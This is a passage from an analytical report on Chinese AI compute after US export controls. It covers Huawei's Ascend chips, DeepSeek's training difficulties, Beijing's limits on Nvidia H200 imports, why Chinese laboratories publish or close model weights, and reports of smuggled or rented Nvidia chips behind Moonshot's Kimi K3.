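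Epoch AI thinks this cooperation could reinforce itself. As more laboratories use Ascend chips, they find more faults, Huawei fixes them, and the next laboratory has less trouble. Nvidia built its lead this way. The controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, which gives Chinese developers a reason to put up with the early difficulties. But according to Epoch AI, they still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so the process has not gone far.

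### Training is the harder test

A company can run a finished model on many separate groups of chips, so if one group fails, the others keep serving customers. In training, thousands of chips have to work on the same calculation for weeks, and a faulty chip or a slow link can hold up all of them. Small arithmetic errors can also build up until the model stops improving. Developers therefore have to trust a new chip and its software much more to train a model on it than to run one.

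According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips in 2025 but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A 36Kr report, translated by ChinaTalk, describes a "relatively serious case of training failure" in mid-2025, when DeepSeek was adapting its software to different chips. The report links the late release of V4 partly to the move from Nvidia to Ascend.

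36Kr's sources also describe disagreements inside DeepSeek about the direction of training, and demands from Liang Wenfeng that were hard to reconcile with the work, so the Ascend chips may not have been the only cause of the delay. ChinaTalk thinks another cause was that DeepSeek was expected, more than other Chinese laboratories, to prove that domestic chips were good enough. Others used smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. If ChinaTalk is right, an effort to make China less dependent on Nvidia set the country's best-known laboratory back by months.

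It is unclear how much of V4's training took place on Ascend chips. Huawei said that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Baptista reports that DeepSeek did not say which chips it used. ChinaTalk concludes that V4 was still an Nvidia-trained model, and Bloomberg's sources said in September that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia for training so far. These accounts are compatible, because the part done on Huawei's chips could have been only a short final stage, which needs far less compute than the main training run.

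The plan for Inner Mongolia is better evidence of what DeepSeek thinks of Ascend. Сизов reports that DeepSeek intends to run models on the 160,000 chips and has no current plan to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well. A company about to own so many chips would have good reason to train on them if it expected this to work. DeepSeek might change its mind after testing them.

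Other developers have completed training runs on Ascend. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of its own chips, using 13.2 trillion tokens. That took about three times as much computation as training DeepSeek's V3. The speech-technology company iFlytek says it trained its Spark X1 model entirely on domestic hardware, and Z.ai says the same of GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026.

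Ascend chips can therefore handle a large training run, at least when Huawei's own engineers are in charge and design the model to suit the chip. None of these models was at the frontier, and the companies have not said how many attempts failed or how much time the engineers lost. Such setbacks matter to a laboratory competing to release the best model, because a delay of a few months can equal the whole gap between Chinese and American models.

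### Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei's largest independent Chinese competitor is Cambricon, a Beijing company. Smaller ones include MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Biren. Alibaba and Baidu also design chips for their own data centres. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects specialist Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to supply 56 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46 percent in 2025. TrendForce expects internet companies' own chips to make up another 23 percent, and foreign suppliers' share to fall from 34 percent to 21 percent.

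Other estimates put Nvidia's share in 2025 much higher but also show it falling. The decline does not prove that Chinese chips have become good substitutes. Their share would have risen even if they had not improved, because Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the ones Washington allowed.

Huawei's Chinese competitors also need the same scarce parts. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei receives 75 percent of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and that this share will fall to 65 percent by 2028 as other chipmakers grow. China Economic Review reports that Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent in two months, and that MetaX and Iluvatar made similar increases. As long as memory is short, a new Chinese chipmaker adds more to the variety of chips than to the total amount of compute.

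### What would show that Ascend had succeeded?

Ascend chips could replace Nvidia's if Chinese laboratories could do the same work on them and get enough of them. Huawei has come closest to this in running models. V4 works on its supernodes, and customers are waiting for more of them and paying higher prices. For a company that mainly needs to serve users, an Ascend chip is a usable but expensive replacement for an Nvidia one.

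Huawei's output in 2027 will show how much its production depends on foreign parts. If it makes more than about 900,000 H100-equivalents that year, after the HBM stockpile has run out and without a large increase in smuggling, China's own factories will have replaced the foreign supplies that the controls cut off. A fall in output would suggest that the growth of 2025 and 2026 came largely from using up old supplies. A lower price for the 950DT would also be a good sign, if customers were still buying all that Huawei could make.

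The best evidence that Ascend can replace Nvidia for training would be a leading laboratory outside Huawei training its main model entirely on Ascend and releasing it on time, especially if the laboratory could have used Nvidia chips instead. DeepSeek will have a chance to do this once its Inner Mongolia data centre is running. The 960DT, which has twice the speed and more than twice the memory speed of the 950DT, should be better for training. If DeepSeek still uses older Nvidia chips for its largest training runs, Huawei will have added to China's supply of compute but not yet replaced Nvidia.

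## Why did Beijing turn away chips that Washington allowed?

The Chinese government turned away most of the Nvidia chips on offer, probably to save customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. It did so even though Chinese AI companies wanted the chips and were short of compute. From July 2026 it let a few large companies buy some H200s for training, the work Chinese chips are least suited to. Security fears and bargaining with Washington may also have influenced Beijing, but they explain less of what it did.

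### From the H20 to the H200

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the company could track the chips or shut them down remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports the regulator's claim that American experts considered both technologies mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such functions.

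Around the same time, Chinese authorities wrote to companies to discourage them from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. In some of the letters, they asked why a company bought H20s instead of Chinese chips and whether it had to, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The letters did not ban the H20, but sales almost disappeared. Nvidia had estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in a quarter if politics allowed, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million, TrendForce reports.

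Beijing was stricter with the H200. In January 2026, the week Washington formally approved the chip for export, Chinese customs authorities told their agents not to let it in, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Officials also told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. The companies had already ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in total, although Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

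In July, Beijing began to make exceptions. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that it told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of the chips if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, all for training, and officials wanted companies to run models mainly on Chinese chips. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026).

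AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people for the estimate that 600,000 more chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion, but Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 89,000 chips at that price. Nvidia may not yet have counted the rest as sales, or the estimate may be too high. If the estimate is right, the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much compute as all the AI chips Huawei expects to make in 2026.

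### Money and customers for Chinese chipmakers

China set up a national chip fund with 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second with 204 billion in 2019. The third, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts total public funding since 2014 at about $150 billion. The government aimed for Chinese factories to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied only about 30 percent.

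CSIS argues that Chinese companies resisted buying domestic chips and equipment for years because foreign ones were better, but became more willing to buy them when the controls made foreign supply unreliable. Chinese manufacturers had 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment before the controls and 35 percent in 2025. Much of that equipment probably makes older kinds of chip, so the increase is weaker evidence about AI processors.

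In October 2025, the Communist Party adopted proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that call for exceptional measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies, and for the use of AI throughout the economy. The proposals don't settle which goal comes first when importing chips is the best way to get more AI. Provinces have added their own targets. Zhejiang, for example, aims to design and make 7- to 3-nanometre chips within five years. Under the controls, Chinese factories can make chips only down to about 7 nanometres.

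Subsidies can pay for a factory but don't guarantee that anyone will buy its chips, so the Chinese government has also restricted what some customers can buy.

| Measure | Who it affects | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Order from the industry ministry, 2024 | Telecom operators | Remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027 |
| City rules, in place by early 2026 | State-owned data centres in Shanghai and some other cities | Buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers |
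| National guidance, autumn 2025 | New data centres with any state funding | Use only Chinese AI chips |
| Import cap, reportedly planned in 2026 | Companies that import advanced AI chips | Stay within a total limit |

The guidance for data centres could have the largest effect on AI developers. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report, estimates that Chinese AI data centres have attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. Most data centres in the country have received some. Regulators told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would consider those further along case by case. One private company that had planned to use Nvidia chips suspended its project before starting construction. Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance applied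 to the whole country.

### Compute now or a chip industry later

Beijing is competing in both AI and chips. If it had given up on making competitive chips, it would have had no reason to refuse Nvidia's, since any extra compute would have helped its AI developers. It also made exceptions for training, which it would not have done if it had lost interest in AI. Its refusal therefore suggests that it was willing to slow its AI developers down to build a chip industry.

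Governments often protect a new industry from imports so that it can sell enough to improve. But Huawei already sells all the AI chips it can make, so keeping out H200s in 2026 could not increase the number it sold that year. Any benefit has to come later. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have more reason to build factories if they expect Nvidia to stay out of the market. Developers who have to use Ascend chips will also find and fix problems in Huawei's software that they could avoid by using Nvidia's.

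Suppose Chinese developers want 10 units of compute a year and Chinese chipmakers can supply 4. Refusing imports for one year leaves the developers 6 units short. Suppose also that the refusal raises domestic output by 2 units a year, starting two years later, and that Washington allows no more sales after the first year. Three years of higher output would make up for that shortfall if compute were equally valuable whenever it arrived.

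But compute that arrives later may be worth less, because rivals will have moved ahead by then. If a unit keeps a share d of its value from one year to the next, the extra output is worth 2d²/(1 − d) of today's units. That is 16.2 units at d = 0.9, far more than the 6 lost, but only 3.3 at d = 0.7. Refusing gains more than it loses if compute loses less than about 21 percent of its value a year. A government should therefore take the chips if it expects the next few years to decide the AI race, but could reasonably refuse them if it expects a long contest.

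The result also depends on whether Washington keeps selling. If imports could always fill the gap, the 2 extra domestic units would only replace foreign ones, and by refusing China would give up 6 units without gaining any later. If there is an even chance of a permanent cut-off, China comes out ahead by refusing as long as compute loses less than about 13 percent of its value a year. Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners learned from Washington's repeated reversals not to rely on American chips.

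Beijing could also have set a quota. In the example, importing 6 units would have met all the demand that Chinese chipmakers could not, without taking customers from them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, suggested in August 2025 that Beijing was doing roughly this with the H20, reserving enough of the market to absorb Huawei's output and letting imports meet the rest. Its 2026 policy on the H200 was similar, with American chips for training and Chinese chips mainly for running models. But a quota of fewer than 200,000 chips was very small compared with orders for two million, so Beijing kept out more chips than was necessary to protect Huawei's current sales.

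### Bargaining, security and favoured companies

Some of this may have been a negotiating tactic. Chen points out in *For Nvidia* that the regulator's summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm. Lutnick had said that the United States would release H20s as China delivered rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. Beijing indicated publicly that the chips were not part of any deal. By showing little interest in them, it could avoid trading magnets for them. It could also hope for a better offer, and within months Washington did offer the much faster H200.

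Bargaining doesn't explain why Beijing then limited H200 imports too, unless it was holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump had said China could not have. It also doesn't explain why officials told data centres to remove foreign chips already installed, since removing them is an expensive way to gain a bargaining position and is hard for the owners to undo.

China had some reason to worry about hidden controls. American lawmakers had proposed requiring location checks on advanced chips, and Trump administration officials were considering location tracking to catch smugglers. The H20 letters were strictest about sensitive government work, and Beijing had earlier limited Tesla cars and iPhones in some places for similar reasons. But if security had been the main concern, Beijing would probably not have let its leading laboratories train their models on H200s. Fear of a shutdown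 might still explain why it preferred Chinese chips for running models, because losing the chips that serve customers could stop services across the country, while a shutdown during training would delay one project.

It is harder to tell whether Beijing wanted to build an industry or to help favoured companies. Cambricon's shares rose by 20 percent, the daily limit, on news of the H20 letters, and Chinese chipmakers have since raised their prices. But pursuing either aim would bring chipmakers more customers and higher profits for several years. If they kept their protection but stopped expanding production or improving their chips, that would suggest favouritism. So far Huawei is increasing its output and CXMT its memory production, which fits better with building an industry.

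### Chips that could stay only in Hong Kong

Beijing has been more tolerant of American chips outside the mainland. Jordamøn reports that officials told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations, while the American licences required the H200s to stay in China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

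Putting the chips in Hong Kong could satisfy both governments, because American export rules treat it as part of China. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong does not have enough electricity for them. Data centres running 600,000 H200s would need about 840 megawatts.

Beijing could more easily keep foreign chips out of the mainland because Chinese companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or elsewhere. The American rule of November 2026 restricted those rentals, so Beijing's own limits hold back Chinese AI companies more than before. If Beijing mainly wants to protect its chipmakers without stopping AI development, it will probably now let in more H200s for training. Kok and colleagues reported on 25 November, six days after the rule took effect, that access to Nvidia chips inside China remained uncertain.

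### What the refusal cost Chinese laboratories

Biden administration officials had estimated that losing the H20 would make it three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced models. High prices also suggest that Chinese companies valued the chips Beijing kept out. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is about $110,000 per chip, four times Nvidia's price, although the server price includes other expensive parts and American limits also contributed to the shortage.

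Small quantities of H200s entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Such large orders would make little sense if the companies were discouraged or thought Chinese chips could already meet their needs.

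The laboratories did have some influence. Liu reports in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that the July exceptions were meant to offset a shortage caused by soaring demand. But companies that want to train the best model this year have different interests from officials who want China to make its own chips in 2030. The state was putting more effort into chipmaking while limiting what its AI developers could do.

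Adding 600,000 H200s would have increased ChinaTalk's central estimate of Chinese compute by about a fifth. Beijing's refusal therefore explains only a small part of the compute gap, but probably a larger part of the shortage of chips suitable for training.

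## Did the controls push Chinese laboratories towards open release?

The controls probably made open release more attractive to a few Chinese laboratories, especially Moonshot and DeepSeek. But they don't explain why Chinese laboratories began to publish their models' weights, or why several stopped in early 2026. Chinese officials promoted open source years before the first chip rule, and many Chinese laboratories built their early models on a model Meta had published. A laboratory's need for attention or revenue explains whether it publishes its weights better than its supply of chips does.

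### Why a shortage of chips could favour open weights

Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had too little compute to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that publishing the weights lets a laboratory use computing capacity that other companies have built. A data centre in the United States can run K3 on Nvidia chips that Moonshot cannot legally buy. Few customers could run K3 at home, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

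A shortage of chips also reduces what a laboratory loses by publishing its model. Suppose a laboratory has 100 possible customers, chips to serve only 20, and a profit of $1 million on each customer it serves. If it publishes its model, other companies offer the same service and competition cuts its profit to $300,000 per customer. The laboratory still serves 20 customers, so it loses $14 million. With enough chips for all 100, it would lose $70 million. If the publicity from publishing is worth $30 million either way, the laboratory gains by publishing only when it is short of chips.

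However, a laboratory with plenty of chips but only 20 customers would also lose just $14 million. An unknown start-up therefore has good reason to publish even if it can buy all the chips it wants.

Outside developers may also improve a published model at no cost to the laboratory. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

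*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 adapted versions. The best adapted versions often matched or beat the official ones on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Some of the highest scores could be luck, because there were over nine times as many adapted versions as official models. The advantage was also largest for small models, so it is a weak reason for a laboratory to release its flagship model openly.

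Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity encouraged Chinese laboratories to share their work, because a laboratory that starts from another's model avoids the cost of training its own. For example, turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 cost less than $300,000 in extra training. But these savings go to rivals, so the laboratory that paid for the original training benefits from publishing only if others publish in return or if it gains in some other way.

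Publishing a model's weights has some advantages that a Chinese laboratory would have even with plenty of compute. Customers who distrust a Chinese service can run the model on computers they control. Publishing may also give some protection against American sanctions. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited in the technology newsletter Interconnected, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights.

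### What happened around American policy announcements

Jin and colleagues tested whether interest in open models rose when the United States tightened its policies. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each project has a repository, and programmers who want to use or change it can make a personal copy, called a fork.

Jin and colleagues counted forks within five weeks of four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Compared with the week before each event, weekly forks per thousand language-model repositories rose by an average of 143 among Chinese developers and 12 among American ones. The difference was largest around the export controls. They also compared these repositories with others, to separate interest in AI from a general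 rise in programming.

They then looked at research papers posted online from 2022 to 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for six ways of saving resources:

- making models smaller
- adapting a model by changing only a few of its parameters
- running models more efficiently
- training with less compute
- using less memory
- running models on phones and other small devices

After the October 2022 controls, Chinese output on such topics grew relative to American output. This fits the idea that a shortage of chips pushed research towards efficiency, although the study doesn't link any paper to a particular laboratory's shortage.

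The count may also exaggerate the shift, because it compares numbers of contributions rather than their share of each country's research. Suppose Chinese and American researchers each start with 1,000 contributions, and 10 percent of each country's contributions are always about efficiency. If China's total grows to 2,000 and America's to 1,200, China will have 80 more efficiency contributions than America, though neither country has changed its priorities. Jin and colleagues report that China's AI research did grow sharply relative to America's.

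### Why the rise in forks is weak evidence

Jin and colleagues report an association, and their method cannot establish more than that. They infer where developers are from the time of day, counting forks made before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, and if the study does too, the "Chinese" hours include the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. They also cover three-quarters of the day. If forks were spread evenly around the clock, that alone would make the Chinese rise three times as large as the American one. It would not explain a twelvefold difference, but some of the "Chinese" rise may have come from other countries.

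The rise might also have happened without any new policy. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese and American developers adopt a new open model at similar rates at first, but that Chinese adoption keeps growing after American adoption levels off. A larger Chinese increase over a few weeks could therefore occur without any announcement from Washington. Other events also fell within the study's periods. DeepSeek's release of V3, in the same month as the December 2024 controls, gave developers a separate reason to copy language-model code.

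Even a reliable link between controls and forks would be weak evidence of why laboratories publish. A fork records a programmer's decision to use something already public, and Chinese developers often copied American models. Fear of losing access to American technology could lead them to copy Meta's Llama without making any Chinese laboratory more willing to publish. More demand for open models might encourage laboratories to supply them, but Jin and colleagues do not test whether it did.

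They do find that Chinese laboratories released many more open models after 2022. But laboratories everywhere began releasing more models after ChatGPT came out.

### Open source before the chip rules

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's 2017 national AI plan already used the phrase "open source and openness". MERICS (2021), a German institute that studies China, lists later steps, including a 2018 white paper that called for breakthroughs in open-source AI software. The March 2021 five-year plan was the first to include open source, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Interconnected reports that later that year the industry ministry set a target of two or three globally influential open-source communities by 2025.

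Earlier American restrictions, including those on Huawei, may have encouraged these policies. The Jamestown Foundation traces the government's emphasis on open source to 2020, when officials worried about depending on Western platforms. MERICS also describes open source as a way for China to rely less on foreign technology as American export controls expanded. The policy therefore began before the 2022 chip rule, when the fear was of losing foreign software rather than of running short of chips.

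The immediate example of open release for Chinese AI laboratories came from an American company, Meta, which released Llama in 2023 and faced no chip controls. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama as they rushed to answer ChatGPT. Meta argued that companies wanted models they could customise and run themselves, and acknowledged that it would benefit if many of them used Llama.

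### The move towards closed models in early 2026

Several Chinese laboratories began to keep important models closed while chips were still scarce, which suggests that the shortage was not the main reason they had published earlier ones.

| Date | Model | Weights | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Alibaba's first trillion-parameter model | Closed | Sells cloud computing |
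| March 2026 | MiniMax M2.7 | Closed at launch | Had listed its shares in January |
| Spring 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo | Closed | Had listed its shares in January |
| Spring 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed | Sells cloud computing |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Open | Looking for its first outside investors |
| June 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Open | Planning a second share listing |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open after 11 days | Start-up short of compute |

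ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the move to closed models to a need for revenue. The success of DeepSeek's open models had led other laboratories to release their own in 2025, but the attention they gained did not pay for chips or training. MiniMax released its first closed model, M2.7, two months after going public, according to CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades*.

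Alibaba gave different reasons, unrelated to compute, for closing its Qwen3.5-Omni model. According to Digital Today, the company said developers had shown relatively little interest in the earlier open version, and a Qwen researcher said building the best flagship mattered more than releasing smaller models.

Then DeepSeek published V4 under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use and sell it. Moonshot followed with K3 and, by November, K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Alibaba also promised to publish Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Chips were scarce throughout this period, so the shortage cannot explain why some companies closed their models and others then opened theirs.

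Scarcity is a better explanation of the differences between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which run their own cloud services, have kept many of their best models closed, while DeepSeek and Moonshot, which cannot serve everyone who wants to use their models, publish theirs. But cloud companies also have more revenue to lose from open release, so the same pattern would appear even if chips were irrelevant. Z.ai fits the scarcity explanation poorly. A Chinese blogger translated by ChinaTalk said a lack of compute for serving users held back its open GLM-5.1, yet Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed at about the same time.

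### What a laboratory gains by publishing

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that Chinese laboratories originally published their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, particularly from Silicon Valley. It also argues that most of them had much the same aim as OpenAI and Anthropic, which was to build the best model they could. Moonshot's history supports the claim that laboratories needed attention. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish later ones.

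Webster notes that DeepSeek's sudden fame also showed other start-ups how open release could help them find investors and recruits. A little-known company with few paying customers gives up little revenue by releasing its models openly. This explains why open release suited Chinese start-ups in 2023 and 2024, and why it suited MiniMax less once the company had public shareholders.

DeepSeek may have chosen open release more because of its founder's convictions than for financial reasons. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that China should contribute to technical progress instead of relying on other countries' inventions. DeepSeek kept releasing its models openly in April 2026, when it needed money and other laboratories were closing theirs.

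The best evidence that compute matters is the licence for K3. A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. Interconnected expects these deals to give Moonshot a share of the revenue, and thinks Moonshot almost certainly needs other companies' computers to meet demand. Moonshot could then earn money from chips it doesn't own. Goldman Sachs thinks other Chinese laboratories could also charge cloud companies for hosting their models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*).

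The overload in July did not cause Moonshot to publish K3's weights, however, because the company had already promised to do so when it announced the model. It may have expected the shortage, but it had also published its previous models. The licence also has a disadvantage for Moonshot, because the US government can more easily forbid American companies to deal with it once they need a contract.

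### Xi Jinping's endorsement

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi called on countries to encourage open source and sharing in AI. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) describes this as a challenge to American dominance. China can present its models as a gift to poorer countries while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. Open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which Webster thinks may appeal to leaders who want to retaliate for the chip controls.

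Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and Webster argues that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two aims. Nine days before the speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. A government cannot do this once anyone can download the model.

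The state has spent little on open models compared with chips, according to ChinaTalk. Xi's speech came more than three years after Chinese laboratories began publishing language models, so it cannot have caused the practice, but it may have made companies more willing to continue. Alibaba announced its plan for Qwen3.8 within days of the speech, though K3's success could explain the announcement equally well.

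Safety rules could reduce open release even if chips remain scarce. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for releasing weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will assess four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will find it easiest to release models that trail its competitors', because a model that is weaker than the best open model in these areas can follow the standard procedure. One that matches the leading closed models in any of them needs an analysis showing that it is safely below critical thresholds.

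### Escalation, substitution or neither?

Open release is not good evidence of escalation, because publishing a finished model takes little extra money, staff or compute. A laboratory could publish because it was trying harder to attract users, or because it had given up on selling the model.

Moonshot and DeepSeek release their models openly partly as a cheap substitute for having more chips of their own, since other companies' chips can serve users whom they cannot. The controls probably strengthened this motive. But open release seems mostly independent of the controls, because the state's interest in open source, Meta's example and the start-ups' need for attention would all have existed without a chip shortage.

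The substitution also works only for running models, because a company that hosts K3 does not lend Moonshot its chips to train the next version. Publishing can bring in ideas, recruits and perhaps licence fees, but Moonshot still has to find its own training compute.

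## How much of China's progress relied on American chips and models?

Most leading Chinese laboratories have trained their recent models on American chips, including chips the controls were meant to keep from them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best-known example. It is less clear how much these laboratories have learned from American models, because those who accuse them of copying have published little evidence. In autumn 2026, the US government restricted offshore compute while American AI companies made their models harder to copy. By late November, Z.ai was behind schedule on its next large model, and Tencent had warned that its own would take longer.

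### Smuggled and rented chips

Besides the American chips they could legally buy, Chinese companies have used better ones by renting computers abroad or buying smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that these two routes provide almost half of Chinese compute.

These chips probably matter more for training than their share suggests, because Chinese companies use domestic chips mainly to run finished models. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that all the training in China needs about 128,000 H100-equivalents, and that Chinese companies rent about eight times as many abroad. Rented chips could therefore do all of China's training if enough of them were in large clusters.

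Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models partly in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot and based on people with direct knowledge of the work. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models so far from home. The shift abroad began in April 2025, when the United States blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. DeepSeek was an exception, but it still depended on American chips, because it kept training in China with Nvidia chips it had stockpiled.

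Renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia was legal until the rule of November 2026, so a Chinese laboratory that trained its models there was not necessarily evading the controls. Legality matters for enforcement, but much less for judging how Chinese developers perform without American chips, because a laboratory that rents the chips legally is still using them.

### Which chips trained Kimi K3?

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking American export rules on 22 July 2026, six days after the company announced K3. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Kratsios as writing that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese ones.

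Other accounts come mostly from unnamed people. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* summarises a report by The Information in which three people said that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg found that Alibaba, a major investor in Moonshot, had supplied a cluster of 20,000 older Nvidia chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Bloomberg also obtained financing documents for a smaller deal.

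| Claim | Basis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot bought GB300 servers and used GB300s in Thailand | Kratsios's post, with no published evidence | Moonshot and Nvidia did not answer requests for comment |
| K3's training included Blackwell chips | Three unnamed people | None reported |
| Alibaba supplied 20,000 H200s for K3 | Several unnamed people | Alibaba denied that they were H200s, but did not deny the deal |
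| Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 B300 servers in China | Financing documents | Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business with the servers' owner |

K3 very likely used Nvidia chips. Alibaba had strong reason to reject the whole Bloomberg report if it was false, but disputed only the type of chip. A cluster of that size could also have done much of the work on K3. If the chips were as fast as H200s, they could have repeated the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about six days, or done ten times as much training in two months.

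The type of chip affects whether the arrangement was legal. Hardly any H200s had legally entered mainland China by July 2026, so if Alibaba supplied 20,000 of them, they were probably abroad or smuggled. If the chips were H800s that Alibaba had bought before October 2023, the arrangement could have been legal. H20s would have been legal too, but 20,000 of them are only about as fast as 3,000 H100s. The Next Web notes that the location of the chips is also unclear.

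The evidence for Blackwells is weaker. A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company could access them through South-East Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them. The Information's sources gave a different account, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. They said two Chinese companies had Blackwells in their own data centres but neither had enough to train K3, so Moonshot had to link small groups of chips in different data centres.

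These accounts are compatible, since a laboratory can use different chips for experiments, main training and later stages. But they may not be independent, because officials and journalists could have relied on some of the same people. Some summaries also overstate Kratsios's post. OODA Loop reports that Kratsios said Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand, but he is quoted as saying only that Moonshot had access to chips there and probably used them for training.

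The financing documents are the only ones that have come to light, and the deal they describe cannot explain K3, because Moonshot had announced the model the month before. If each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal covers only 256 chips. Stan reports that the records no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked about them, and that Bloomberg could not find out whether anyone had an American licence for the chips.

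Moonshot also runs its models on American chips, Nvidia's H20s, according to Tom's Hardware. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 on their clouds, and wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue. All the chips that these reports connect with K3 come from Nvidia.

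### What a laboratory gains by distillation

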